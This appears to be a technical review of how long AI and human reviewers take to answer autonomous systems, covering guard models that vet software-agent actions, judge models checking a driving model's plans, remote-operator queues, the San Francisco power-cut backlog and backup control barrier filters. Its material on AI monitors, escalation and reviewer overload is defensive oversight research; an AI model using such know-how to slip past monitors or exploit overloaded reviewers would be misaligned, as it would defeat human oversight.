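Some of the slow reasoning can be done before an alarm. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, which does this reasoning during normal operation and stores the results. One model marks possible landing sites in the camera image, such as empty flat roofs. Another lists general dangers in the area, such as high temperature or being near people. For each danger, the system uses known safe scenes to set a threshold for how close a scene's embedding can be to the danger's before the scene is treated as unsafe. After an alarm, a conventional planner searches for a path that avoids the unsafe areas and reaches one of the stored sites.

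Ganai and colleagues measured these average times on a drone:

| Task | When | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding landing sites | in advance | 5.82 s |
| Listing dangers | in advance | 3.68 to 15.65 s, depending on the model |
| Setting thresholds | in advance | 3.91 to 5.43 s |
| Checking for dangers | after the alarm | 0.011 s |
| Planning a path | after the alarm | 1.28 s |

The quick check was about as accurate as asking a slow model directly, but its results depended heavily on the embedding model. The next table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of dangerous scenes and the share of safe scenes that a method classifies correctly. The boat and car scenes are synthetic descriptions, and the last column comes from a four-legged robot in a room under construction.

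| Method | Boats | Cars | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Asking o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Asking o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Ganai and colleagues emphasise that FORTRESS can reach 0.90 in every domain, but it needs one embedding model for the robot and another for the boats. A designer has to choose one before knowing the results. Averaged over the three columns, FORTRESS scores 0.86 with the best single embedding model, against 0.84 for o3-mini. On the walking robot, FORTRESS with Qwen2 recognised 82% of the dangerous scenes, while o3-mini recognised 95% and o4-mini all of them. The clear advantage of FORTRESS is speed, since the two slow models took about 3 s per answer.

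In a simulated city, FORTRESS found safe paths to rooftops in more than 90% of cases. A planner based on AESOP did worse because it ignored dangers such as a fire engine or a crowd on a roof. Another baseline kept its distance from every object, even harmless ones, and often found no path. On a real drone, FORTRESS avoided model roofs with a fire, a building site and parked vehicles, and landed on a roof garden.

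FORTRESS still has to wait for its path planner. The planning time had a standard deviation of 0.55 s, so a plan may well take over 2 s. Ganai and colleagues prove that the drone will fly safely to its goal if the planner finds a path with enough clearance and the drone follows it closely. They do not prove that such a path exists when the alarm sounds, or that the drone stays safe while the planner searches. AESOP's shared plans provide this missing guarantee, so a designer could use FORTRESS to supply the landing sites and AESOP to keep several within reach.

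Stored answers also go out of date, and they cover only what a person or model anticipated. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) measures the delay when an answer is missing. A robot arm had stored judgements about which pairs of objects are dangerous together, and it could look up all eight in under 0.02 ms. When the researchers removed the entry for a hot soldering iron and a power drill, the system had to ask Claude Sonnet 4.6, which took a median of 2.11 s. The system then stored the answer, so each missing entry caused a delay only once. But a robot still needs a safe way to wait the first time it encounters an unforeseen danger.

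A model can also choose a temporary recovery while a person remains the final reviewer. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a model that interprets images picks one of several prepared manoeuvres for an autonomous boat, and the boat carries out that manoeuvre until a human operator takes over. The researchers evaluated the model's choices on 40 harbour scenes and tested the full sequence of alert, manoeuvre and human override in one run on the water. For the operator's decision to matter, the temporary manoeuvre must also leave the other options open, and the operator may need far longer to decide than the few seconds AESOP allows for a model.

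## How long AI and human reviewers take

Every method described so far needs a value for the review latency L, but L varies from one review to the next. Its distribution usually has a long tail of slow answers, so a system that is safe during a typical wait may not be safe during a long one.

L is the total time the system takes to sense the problem, transmit the request, queue for a free reviewer, wait for the reviewer's decision, and carry it out. Each of these five delays has a minimum, but few have a natural maximum. For example, a mobile connection that usually transmits a request in a fifth of a second can drop out for a minute.

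The average of L is easy to calculate because it is the sum of the averages of the five delays, but averages are a poor guide to safety. The car in the first section left its reviewer 1.58 s to answer. If a reviewer takes 1.57 s on average and the times are spread evenly around that average, almost half the answers come too late. A high percentile is a better guide, but if reviews are frequent, one will eventually exceed it, as the calculation for AESOP's 95th-percentile limit showed.

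A guarantee therefore requires an upper bound on L or an enforced timeout. Engineers can sometimes prove a bound for a small program that runs alone on a processor, but not for a person or for a language model on a shared server. Without a proven bound, the monitor needs a timer that triggers the fallback controller before the switching deadline. The latency distribution shows how often this will cause an unnecessary stop.

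### AI reviewers

In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) describe a small language model that reviews every action a software agent proposes and decides whether to execute it, ask the user or refuse. They timed it on 277 steps of an agent that used GPT-5.5. On average, the review took 1.57 s per step and the agent's work took 3.75 s, so an agent that waits for each review takes 42% longer. Another guard model, LlamaGuard, took 0.15 s, although it has twice as many parameters. It writes about 3 tokens (words or parts of words) per verdict, while Safety Sentry writes 78, which include a reason and, where necessary, a question for the user.

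A designer can't set a timeout from these averages, which also leave out the time a person takes to answer when the verdict is "ask". Suppose the guard passes 5% of actions to people, who need 50 s on average. The mean review time is then 4.1 s, but most reviews take about 1.6 s and the rest usually take far longer than 4 s.

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) also measured the slow end of the distribution of review times. The paper studied Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA driving model that produces a written statement of intent and a planned path for the next 6.4 s. It makes a new plan every 0.1 s. A second model checks whether the path matches the stated intent. A mismatch is a useful warning that a plan may be unsafe. Of 100 plans, 26 were mismatched, and 27% of those were unsafe, compared with 3% of the others.

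| Judge | Median time | 95th percentile | Mismatches found (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.002 s | 0.003 s | 9 | 13 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.10 s | 0.16 s | 23 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.75 s | 12.3 s | 21 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.5 s | 45.6 s | 23 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not timed | not timed | 21 | 4 |

More than half of the plan is usually over by the time DeepSeek's verdict arrives, and in one case in twenty the verdict takes almost twice as long as the plan. Qwen is the smaller model, but it was eight times slower because it wrote about 4,760 tokens per verdict, mostly hidden reasoning, compared with 690 for DeepSeek. The two models also ran on different hardware. Capping the number of tokens would shorten the longest waits, but a judge cut off mid-reasoning may not have reached a verdict.

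Jev checks plans almost as fast as the planner produces them because it returns only a probability for each possible answer and writes no text. It found as many mismatches as the slow judges but raised about three times as many false alarms as DeepSeek. A designer could let Jev check every plan and pass only the ones it flags to a slower judge. But Jev flagged 45 of the 100 plans in this benchmark, and that rate would soon overload a judge that needs several seconds per plan. Everyday driving would probably produce fewer alarms, because Yu and colleagues selected the plans for variety.

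Requiring two flagged plans in a row would reduce the load and add only 0.1 s to detection. When Yu and colleagues tested this rule with Qwen, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 58% to 88%, but the share of mismatches found fell from 88% to 60%.

### Drivers who take over

A driver who takes over from an automated car is a reviewer with no queue or network delay. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined takeover times from 129 studies. The average was about 2.7 s, but the averages under individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 s to almost 20 s. Drivers were slower if they were holding a phone or looking at something other than the road, and faster if the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. Takeover times also varied more in conditions with longer averages.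 A designer who plans for the overall average will therefore underestimate the longest takeover times, especially for distracted drivers.

These times usually end when the driver first brakes, steers or switches off the automation. The driver may need longer to understand the traffic well enough to choose the right manoeuvre.

UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without constant attention from the driver, uses a timeout instead of an average. When the car needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre no sooner than 10 s after the demand, slowing to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². For an event the car can foresee, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. This is the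 condition for a safe wait from the first section, with L replaced by a fixed waiting period.

A car travels a long way during the waiting period. The regulation originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, at which a car covers 167 m in 10 s and needs another 35 m to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². Since 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h, at which these distances are 361 m and 163 m. At that speed, the car must identify the event more than half a kilometre ahead. Ten seconds is far too long for a sudden obstacle, so the regulation requires the car to brake or steer by itself and leaves the human reviewer only the decisions that can wait.

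### Remote operators and their queue

Robotaxis and driverless trucks have no driver, so they send their questions to remote operators. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on seven companies in the United States by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, collected figures for the delay between vehicles and operators. Average one-way delays ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 s, and the longest reported worst case was 0.5 s. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives medians of 0.15 s for operators in the United States and 0.25 s for those abroad. A median shows even less about the slowest messages than an average does, because it would stay the same if the slowest tenth took a minute.

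These figures cover only transmission. The senator's letter to Aurora asked for a more useful figure, the time from a request until a person begins to deal with it. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, does not give this time, but explains that a truck that receives no answer makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This fallback matters more for safety than the average delay, provided that the truck can always complete it without help. The senator's report points out that a vehicle may need advice because it can't complete such a manoeuvre by itself.

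According to the report, no federal standard or research has established how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous. Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced a bill that would set standards for the delay between vehicle and operator. If the standards cover only connection delay, they will leave out the time spent in the queue for an operator, which can be a hundred times longer.

Suppose ten operators share a queue and need 30 s per case on average, so together they can finish 20 cases a minute. Requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ per minute, and operators answer them in order. The handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most cases are short and a few are very long. A standard formula, named after the Danish engineer Erlang, then gives the chance of waiting longer than t minutes for an operator:

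P(wait > t) = C e^(−(20 − λ)t)

C is the chance that all ten operators are busy when a request arrives, and 20 − λ is their spare capacity in requests a minute. At 18 requests a minute, C is 0.67 and the spare capacity is 2. The chance of waiting more than a minute is therefore 0.67 × e^(−2), or 9%, and the mean wait is 0.67/2 minutes, or 20 s.

| Requests per minute | Mean wait for an operator | Share that wait over a minute |
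|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.8 s | under 0.01% |
| 15 | 3.7 s | 0.2% |
| 18 | 20 s | 9% |
| 19 | 50 s | 30% |
| 21 | grows without limit | approaches 100% |

When the load rises by half, from 12 to 18 requests a minute, the mean wait rises 26-fold. At 21 requests a minute, the operators fall behind by one case a minute, so after an hour about 60 cases are waiting and a new request waits about three minutes. A company that measures response times only on quiet days may therefore have little warning of how slow its operators will be on busy ones. Two more operators would reduce the mean wait at 18 requests a minute from 20 s to less than 3 s.

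Once an operator picks up the case, deliberation begins:

| At 18 requests per minute | Mean | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for an operator | 20 s | 126 s |
| Handling the case | 30 s | 138 s |
| Both together | 50 s | 187 s |

The mean wait and the mean case length add up to the mean total time, but their percentiles can't be added this way because a long wait and a long case seldom coincide in this model. In practice they may coincide often, since a difficult situation can both fill the queue and make each case harder. Even with the model's figure of 187 s, a car moving at 15 m/s would travel 2.8 km, so a vehicle that depends on remote operators needs a holding state. The exponential distribution also has no upper limit, so some requests will outlast any deadline however many operators the company hires, and the timeout has to handle them.

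### One power cut, many requests

Erlang's formula assumes that requests arrive independently, which they don't when they share a cause. If a single event adds 200 requests to a steady 18 a minute, the ten operators can reduce the backlog by only two cases a minute, so they need about 100 minutes to clear it.

A power cut on 20 December 2025 affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed responses. Some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

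According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the first signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable difficulty with them. At about 5 pm, requests began to rise well above their normal level and operators took longer to respond. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm. The filing does not give the number of requests per minute, so the formula can't be confirmed from it, but a rapid decline after several hours of normal service is what one would expect when demand approaches the operators' capacity.

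Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area for at least part of the time. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo says that not all of the stops occurred at dark signals and that ordinary congestion caused some of them, so the figure is not a count of late answers. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a March 2026 hearing puts the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500, but this appears to confuse stops with cars. The authority also reports that at least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and firefighters heading to two fires found their route blocked.

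A stationary car is in an invariant set if only its own collisions are considered, and according to the filing, the cars wait until an operator has dealt with their request. But the cars were waiting at intersections, where they blocked other people. A timeout that kept the car in place would not have helped. The car would have needed to reach a suitable stopping place before the wait began, or to have a safe way to leave the intersection without an answer from the operator.

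Some robotaxis were also blocking others, so operators might have had to free particular cars first, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. If operators treat every request as independent, they can spend time on a car that cannot move whatever they answer. The delay to a blocked car also depends on the delays to the cars in front of it, which Erlang's formula does not account for.

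In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 operators on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. If each case took 30 s, they could handle 140 a minute, and one simultaneous request from each of the 829 cars would keep them all busy for about six minutes. The cars would then send new requests at the next dark signal. Hiring enough people for the worst hour of the year would be expensive, and most of them would have little to do on other days.

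Waymo has instead reduced the number of requests. Staff now get an alert when questions about failed signals suddenly increase, and they can mark an area as having a power cut, which gives every car there the context it was missing. When requests share a cause, one human judgement can replace hundreds of nearly identical ones, but a mistake can also affect hundreds of cars at once. The marker covers only power cuts, and the next surge may have a cause that staff have no way to mark.

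### When reviewers tire

A timeout limits how long a reviewer can take, but it doesn't ensure that the review is careful. Chen and colleagues cite warnings from human-factors research that frequent confirmation requests lead people to rely too heavily on automation and stop paying attention to alarms. Long shifts may make this worse. Aurora's operators work 12-hour shifts, although Interiano describes breaks, fatigue training and time off for anyone who is too tired.

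Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to examine how a tiring reviewer would affect safety. A language model gives each of 125 actions proposed by a coding agent a risk score. Actions with low scores run immediately, and the reviewer checks the rest. After ℓ reviews, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of reviews the reviewer can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then gets steadily worse, and from the 65th review on catches one dangerous action in five.

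| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the reviewer checks everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, load-aware escalation, which adjusts the number of requests to what the reviewer can handle, lowers the miss rate by 13 to 17 percentage points. Turan emphasises that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. The simulated reviewer never recovers after a rest, and nobody has fitted the curve to data. The actions are also deliberately difficult, which is one reason so many dangerous ones get through even at the best setting. The simulation supports the general point that more review can make a system less safe, but a designer should not copy the 64%.

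Turan's guard can only run an action or send it for review. A system with a fallback controller can also hold the action. When the reviewer is overloaded, the system can then slow down or stop accepting work instead of letting more actions through unchecked. Waymo did this when it suspended its service, though only after the backlog had formed. Software agents can often hold an action more easily than a car can, but they need rules for timeouts and expired approvals.

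Small error rates also add up across many agents. At its balanced setting, Safety Sentry consulted the user on about 5% of the test actions that it should simply have executed. An agent that takes 5.3 s per step, including the review, proposes about 11 actions a minute, so it would generate a needless question roughly every 105 s. If 35 such agents worked without pausing for answers, their needless questions alone would fully occupy ten reviewers who take 30 s per question. Routine work may cause fewer such errors than the test set.

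Chen and colleagues provide a threshold that an operator could lower to make the guard ask less often when the queue gets long. But the guard would then let more doubtful actions run just when something unusual is happening. In the test, the guard already executed 5% of the actions it should have asked about at the balanced setting. It would be safer to leave the threshold alone and give the agents less to do until the queue is shorter.

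Even a quick answer can be wrong. The senator's report describes a National Transportation Safety Board investigation that found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. Every company in the report had claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The report raises the possibility that the operator was looking at outdated information, but does not establish the cause. Checking the verdict against the current state, as Malik's scheduler does, would catch such an error only if the car's own software recognised the stop sign and included the rule that cars must stop for it.

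### Theories in which the answer is immediate

Theoretical work on asking for help often ignores latency. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Zhu and Russell consider an agent that either acts by itself or asks a mentor in each round. If it asks, the mentor's answer arrives in time for the agent to follow it. They prove that, under certain conditions on the mentor's behaviour and the situations that arise, the agent can become almost as good as the mentor at avoiding catastrophe while asking in a shrinking share of rounds.

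A falling rate of questions would be very helpful to busy operators. But if an answer takes several rounds to arrive, the agent has to do something in the meantime, and the mentor's advice may no longer fit the situation. The agent could use a fallback controller to stay in an invariant set until the answer comes. If nothing relevant changed during the wait, the answer would still apply, and the proof could treat the whole wait as one round. However, the situation can change even while the agent holds still, as it did at a dark intersection in San Francisco, where the traffic kept changing around the stopped cars.

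Fleets add another difficulty, because the theory limits the number of requests over a long period but not how many arrive at once. A situation that is unfamiliar to one car is likely to be unfamiliar to others running the same software, so a fleet that rarely requests help can still send hundreds of requests within a few minutes.

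## What the guarantees assume about hazards

A late answer from the reviewer does no harm if the fallback controller takes over in time and works as proved. But the proof covers only hazards that behave as the designer assumed. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, warns that some published guarantees assume almost everything they are meant to prove. In its simplest form, such a theorem states that a system is safe if there is a controller that keeps it safe. Kim applies it to a vehicle that touches a wall while moving towards it at the speed of light. If such a controller is assumed to exist, the theorem classifies the vehicle as safe, even though no brakes could stop it.

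Testing can't replace the missing proof, because a system that has succeeded a million times can still fail on the next attempt. The designer has to examine the assumptions themselves. Six of them matter most for a system that is waiting for review, and fairly ordinary events can break each one:

| Assumption | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The safety margin falls no faster than a stated rate | A child runs out from behind a parked van |
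| Other agents stay within stated behaviour | A cyclist rides faster than the designer allowed for |
| Disturbances stay below a stated size | A gust is stronger than any in the test flights |
| The system measures its state well enough | Rain blinds the camera |
| The holding state stays safe | A drone hovers until its battery is empty |
| The model contains the hazard | The landing pad is on fire |

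### Hazards that appear within reach

Malik's time budget depends on a limit on how fast the safety margin can fall, and no such limit exists when a hazard can appear suddenly. The car at 15 m/s needs 18.75 m to stop. A child could run out from behind a van 15 m ahead, and the margin would instantly drop to −3.75 m, so the only sound bound on the switching deadline is zero seconds. A faster reviewer would not change this. To limit its exposure to hazards it can't yet see, the car has to slow down before it gets that close to the van.

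How much the car has to slow down depends on how fast people move. Suppose a pedestrian becomes visible at the edge of the van, g metres to the side of the car's path, and walks towards the path at speed p. She reaches the path after g/p seconds. The car needs t seconds to detect her and apply the brakes, and can then decelerate at b.

- If the car is at most vg/p metres from the crossing point, it can carry on and pass before she gets there.
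- If it is at least vt + v²/2b metres away, it can stop.

The car is safe at every distance only if these two ranges meet:

vt + v²/2b ≤ vg/p, so v ≤ 2b(g/p − t)

With b = 6 m/s², t = 0.5 s and a pedestrian who walks at 2 m/s, the car can drive at up to 3 m/s if it passes 1.5 m from the van, and up to 12 m/s if it passes 3 m away. If the pedestrian runs at 4 m/s, the limit drops to 3 m/s when the car passes 3 m away, and no speed is safe at 1.5 m. The formula covers only people who step in front of the car, not people who walk into its side. If the car needs a reviewer's opinion on whether to pass the van, it has to ask before it enters this stretch.

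Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *OcclusionCBF*, build this caution into a backup barrier filter. A sensing module marks the regions that the robot can't see. The filter assumes that an obstacle could be anywhere in them and could move in any direction at up to a stated speed v_o. For a moment s seconds ahead, it therefore enlarges each region by

v_o s + r

where r allows for the size of the robot and the obstacle and for errors in perception. The filter permits a command only if the backup manoeuvre would stay outside all the growing regions and end in a state from which the robot can remain safe. At a blind crossing, the robot slows down before it can see whether anything is coming. An ordinary barrier filter, which counts only visible vehicles, may follow the nominal command until it is too late to stop.

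Kim and colleagues prove that their filter avoids every hidden obstacle whose motion the prediction covers. In randomised simulations, the filter had the highest success rate of the methods compared at every obstacle density, and they also ran it on a real robot. But the proof applies between sensor updates, and after each update the filter must check the current state again. If a lorry pulls up beside the robot and creates a new blind region, this check may fail, and then the theorem no longer applies.

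The growing regions also limit how long a robot can wait. If a hidden obstacle can move at 2 m/s and its region starts 10 m from a stationary robot, the region reaches the robot after 5 s, so standing still is not an invariant set in this model. The robot can wait longer only if new sensor readings keep showing that the space in between is empty, which means its sensors have to keep working throughout the review.

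### Agents that exceed their limits

Moving obstacles make safety harder even for a robot that can stop instantly. Suppose such a robot moves at speed u towards an obstacle that approaches it at speed v_o. The distance d between them changes at the rate −u − v_o, and the barrier condition with α(d) = γd becomes

u ≤ γd − v_o

Kim calls the obstacle's part of this expression a "virtual drift" because the robot cannot control it. When d is close to zero, the robot has to retreat as fast as the obstacle advances. If γ is 0.5 per second and the robot can retreat at no more than 1.5 m/s, no command satisfies the condition once an obstacle advancing at 3 m/s is within 3 m.

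If a designer assumed that obstacles move at no more than 1 m/s, the proof for the same robot would be correct, but the faster obstacle would still hit it. Assuming a very high limit is safer but requires slower travel, as the permitted speeds beside the parked van show.

### How model error grows

A backup policy's simulated path also depends on the model of the machine itself. Let y(t) be the predicted path and x(t) the real one, both starting from the same state. They follow

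ẏ = f(y) and ẋ = f(x) + disturbance

where the disturbance, such as wind, never exceeds the size w. Let E be the distance between the two paths. With a Lipschitz constant K, the rates of change of two states that are E apart differ by at most KE, so the distance between the paths obeys

Ė ≤ KE + w

Multiply both sides by e^(−Kt) and rearrange, and the quantity Ee^(−Kt) turns out to grow at a rate of at most we^(−Kt). Adding this up from the start to time t and multiplying by e^(Kt) gives

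E(t) ≤ (w/K)(e^(Kt) − 1)

At first the error grows roughly as wt. Later the error already present produces most of the new error, and the growth becomes exponential.

Some fallback controllers avoid this growth because they pull nearby paths together. Control engineers call such dynamics contracting. If the paths approach each other at a rate k, the inequality becomes Ė ≤ −kE + w, and its solution is

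E(t) ≤ (w/k)(1 − e^(−kt))

which never exceeds w/k. The next table compares the two bounds for a disturbance of 0.1:

| Time | General bound, K = 1 | Contracting bound, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 2 s | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| 5 s | 14.7 | 0.10 |
| 10 s | 2,203 | 0.10 |

For example, if wind pushes a hovering drone at up to 1 m/s and its controller corrects position errors at a rate of 0.5 per second, the drone stays within 2 m of its target however long the review takes.

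The general bound is often far too pessimistic because it must hold for every system with the same K, including an upright pole that falls faster the further it leans. For the car, K is also 1, but a constant error of 0.1 m/s² in the acceleration shifts the position by only 1.25 m after 5 s.

A robust invariant set is another way to remove the growth. The fallback controller can keep the system inside such a set despite every disturbance up to the stated size, so the prediction has to be accurate only until the system enters the set. If that takes 2 s, the relevant error in the table is 0.64, even if the system then waits there for an hour.

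In *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances*, Abate and Coogan (2020) combine such a set with a different way of bounding the path. They split the equations of motion into increasing and decreasing parts, then run two linked simulations, one for each end of the possible range. The results form a box that contains every state the system could reach. For a car that starts at 15 m/s and brakes at between 5 and 6 m/s², the two simulations end after 22.5 m and 18.75 m, so 3.75 m of extra clearance is enough. Every system has such a split, but finding a useful one generally takes expertise.

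### Backup filters for imperfect models

Three recent designs add error bounds to the backup barrier filter. They differ in what the designer has to know in advance.

The simplest design requires only a limit on the size of the disturbance. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues, 2024) surrounds the predicted backup path with a tube whose radius is the error bound. The whole tube must stay in the safe set, and its end must lie inside a robust invariant set. The real system then stays safe under any disturbance within the limit.

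With the exponential bound on the tube, a longer horizon can shrink the recoverable set, which never happens with an exact model. In the paper's first simulation, a vehicle that can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² meets a disturbance of 0.08. The tube's final radius is 0.2 for a horizon of 1.25 s, but it would be 11.8 for 5 s, and hardly any state would leave room for it. The filter therefore works best with a backup policy that reaches safety quickly or is contracting. The second simulation uses a contracting policy on a spacecraft that must not rotate faster than 1 radian per second. Under the disturbance, the spacecraft exceeded this limit several times with an ordinary backup filter but stayed within it with the robust filter.

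A tube that always allows for the worst disturbance wastes room when the real one is mild. Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, estimate the disturbance by comparing the machine's measured motion with the motion its model predicts. They need a limit w on the size of the disturbance and another limit, c, on how fast it can change. For an observer that corrects its estimate at a rate λ, the error after t seconds is at most

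we^(−λt) + (c/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

In the example, w is 0.08 and c can be 0.016 per second. With λ = 2 per second, the error bound falls from 0.08 towards 0.008. The filter can then let the vehicle approach the edge of the safe set faster than the first design allows.

However, the estimate is for the current disturbance, and the system would follow the backup path later. In another 5 s, the disturbance could change by 0.08, which is as much as its largest possible size. The estimate is therefore useful for a manoeuvre lasting a second or two but gives little information about the rest of a long review. A sudden gust would also break the limit on the rate of change, even if it stayed below the limit on size.

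The third design suits errors that stay constant, such as a wrong value for a drone's mass. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each unknown quantity is fixed and lies within a stated range. As the machine moves, an estimator narrows the ranges, and the filter reduces its safety margins to match. The method was tested on a simulated quadrotor that had six unknown quantities, including drag and mass, and was about 59% heavier than its model. An ordinary backup filter intervened too late and let the quadrotor fall below its minimum height, while the adaptive filter kept it safe.

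The simulated task was to insert a payload. If a real drone released its payload, its mass would change and the estimator's bounds would no longer hold. The ranges also narrow only when the motion provides information about the unknown quantities. The filter is safe without this information, but a drone that hovers while it waits may gather little of it and have to keep its large margins.

In all three designs, the robust backup controller takes over if the quadratic program has no solution. The designer must prepare this controller and its invariant set for the worst case, before any estimate has improved. The simulations kept every disturbance and parameter within the assumed limits, so they support the proofs but give no evidence that an engineer could choose correct limits for a real machine.

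### Risk that accumulates

Van Wijk and colleagues suggest computing the limits on a disturbance from simulations or test data. If engineers record the strongest gust in each of 1,000 flights and use the largest value as their limit, the chance of a stronger gust on the next flight can still be as high as 1 in 1,001, even if conditions stay the same. The theorem contains no probabilities, but anyone who relies on this limit accepts a small risk on every flight.

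Such risks add up during a wait. If the chance of failure in each step is p and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.0001 and steps of 0.1 s, the results are as follows:

| Wait | Steps | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 100 | 1% |
| 1 min | 600 | 6% |
| 10 min | 6,000 | 45% |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 97% |

Keeping the risk of a ten-minute wait at 1% would require a failure chance of about 1.7 in a million per step. Real steps are seldom independent, since a gust lasts longer than a tenth of a second. The total chance of failure still cannot exceed np, the number of steps times the failure chance per step, so a designer can safely use 1% for the ten-second wait. With the same chance per step, the upper limit for a ten-minute wait is 60%.

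Engineers often model noise with a normal distribution, which puts no upper limit on the size of a push. A push of more than five standard deviations has a chance of about 1 in 1.7 million, so with a new push every 0.1 s, one happens about every two days. Suppose a hovering drone, wherever it is in its permitted zone, has a chance of at least q each minute of meeting a gust that its motors can't withstand. The chance that it is still in the zone after n minutes is then at most (1 − q)^n, which approaches zero as the wait grows.

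Unbounded noise will usually push a system out of its safe set eventually, whatever the controller does, so the designer has to state a duration along with the probability, for example a 99% chance of staying safe for ten minutes. A guarantee without a time limit can still hold if the noise dies away at the edge of the safe set or can't move the system at all, as with a drone that has landed and is firmly tied down.

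### Errors in measuring the state

The filter calculates its margin from measurements. Suppose the car's sensors can overstate the gap by up to 2 m and understate the speed by up to 1 m/s. When they show 15 m/s, the real speed may be 16 m/s, and the car would then need 2.6 m more to stop. The real margin may therefore be up to 4.6 m smaller than the calculated one, so the designer has to subtract that amount in advance.

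*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the backup method to systems that have only an estimate of their state. It assumes a bound on the estimation error in the small region around the backup set. Under this assumption, if the backup controller can keep the system in that set despite disturbances when it knows the exact state, it can also do so with the estimate.

This assumption is most likely to fail when a system has called for help because its camera image looks strange. The cause may be rain or glare, which also makes the car's position and speed estimates unreliable. The disturbance observer described above would not reveal the problem, because it assumes that the state is measured exactly. If a drone's speed sensor drifts, for example, the error will appear in the observer's estimate as wind. The fallback manoeuvre should therefore rely on sensors that are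 unlikely to fail for the same reason as the camera.

### Holding states that stop being safe

A car that has stopped in a live traffic lane cannot drive into anything, but another driver can hit it from behind. A driver who approaches at 30 m/s, needs 1.5 s to react and brakes at 6 m/s² travels 120 m before stopping. If a bend hides the stopped car until 100 m away, the driver hits it at about 15 m/s. The stopped car may have no command that prevents the collision, which would not have happened if the car had kept moving with the traffic.

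Even on a straight road, the risk of a collision grows the longer a car waits in its lane. As an illustration, if 1,000 vehicles an hour use the lane and one driver in 100,000 fails to avoid a stopped car, the chance of a collision is about 0.003% in ten seconds and 1% in an hour. If the designer tolerates a 0.1% chance, the car can wait about six minutes before it needs either an answer or a better place to wait. It is safer to drive to a lay-by or hard shoulder before waiting, if the car can still get there without the reviewer's help.

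A hovering drone has a clearer deadline because its battery drains at a fairly predictable rate. Take a drone with 20 watt-hours left that uses 200 watts to hover and needs 5 watt-hours to fly to a site and land. It can hover for

(20 − 5)/200 = 0.075 hours, or 4.5 minutes

If wind raises the hovering power to 250 watts, this falls to 3.6 minutes. Once the designer adds the battery's charge to the state, hovering is no longer an invariant set, and 4.5 minutes becomes the switching deadline for a second fallback, landing. That is long enough for 99% of the reviews in the earlier example of ten remote operators, but far too short when a power cut leaves a backlog of more than an hour. The drone therefore needs a landing site that it can use without waiting for a reviewer's answer, and it must stay within reach of that site.

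A filter's proof can be valid even if it leaves out such limits. In their second simulation, van Wijk and colleagues use a filter to keep a quadrotor above a minimum height after its human operator has lost the connection. The backup controller levels the drone and applies full thrust, about twice the drone's weight. The backup set contains nearly level states in which the drone is not sinking, and full thrust keeps the drone in this set by making it climb forever. The filter only uses this predicted climb to check safety, so the simulated drone need not climb away. But the safe set doesn't include limits on the battery or the airspace above the drone, and both would matter if the operator stayed disconnected for long.

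### Hazards defined by meaning

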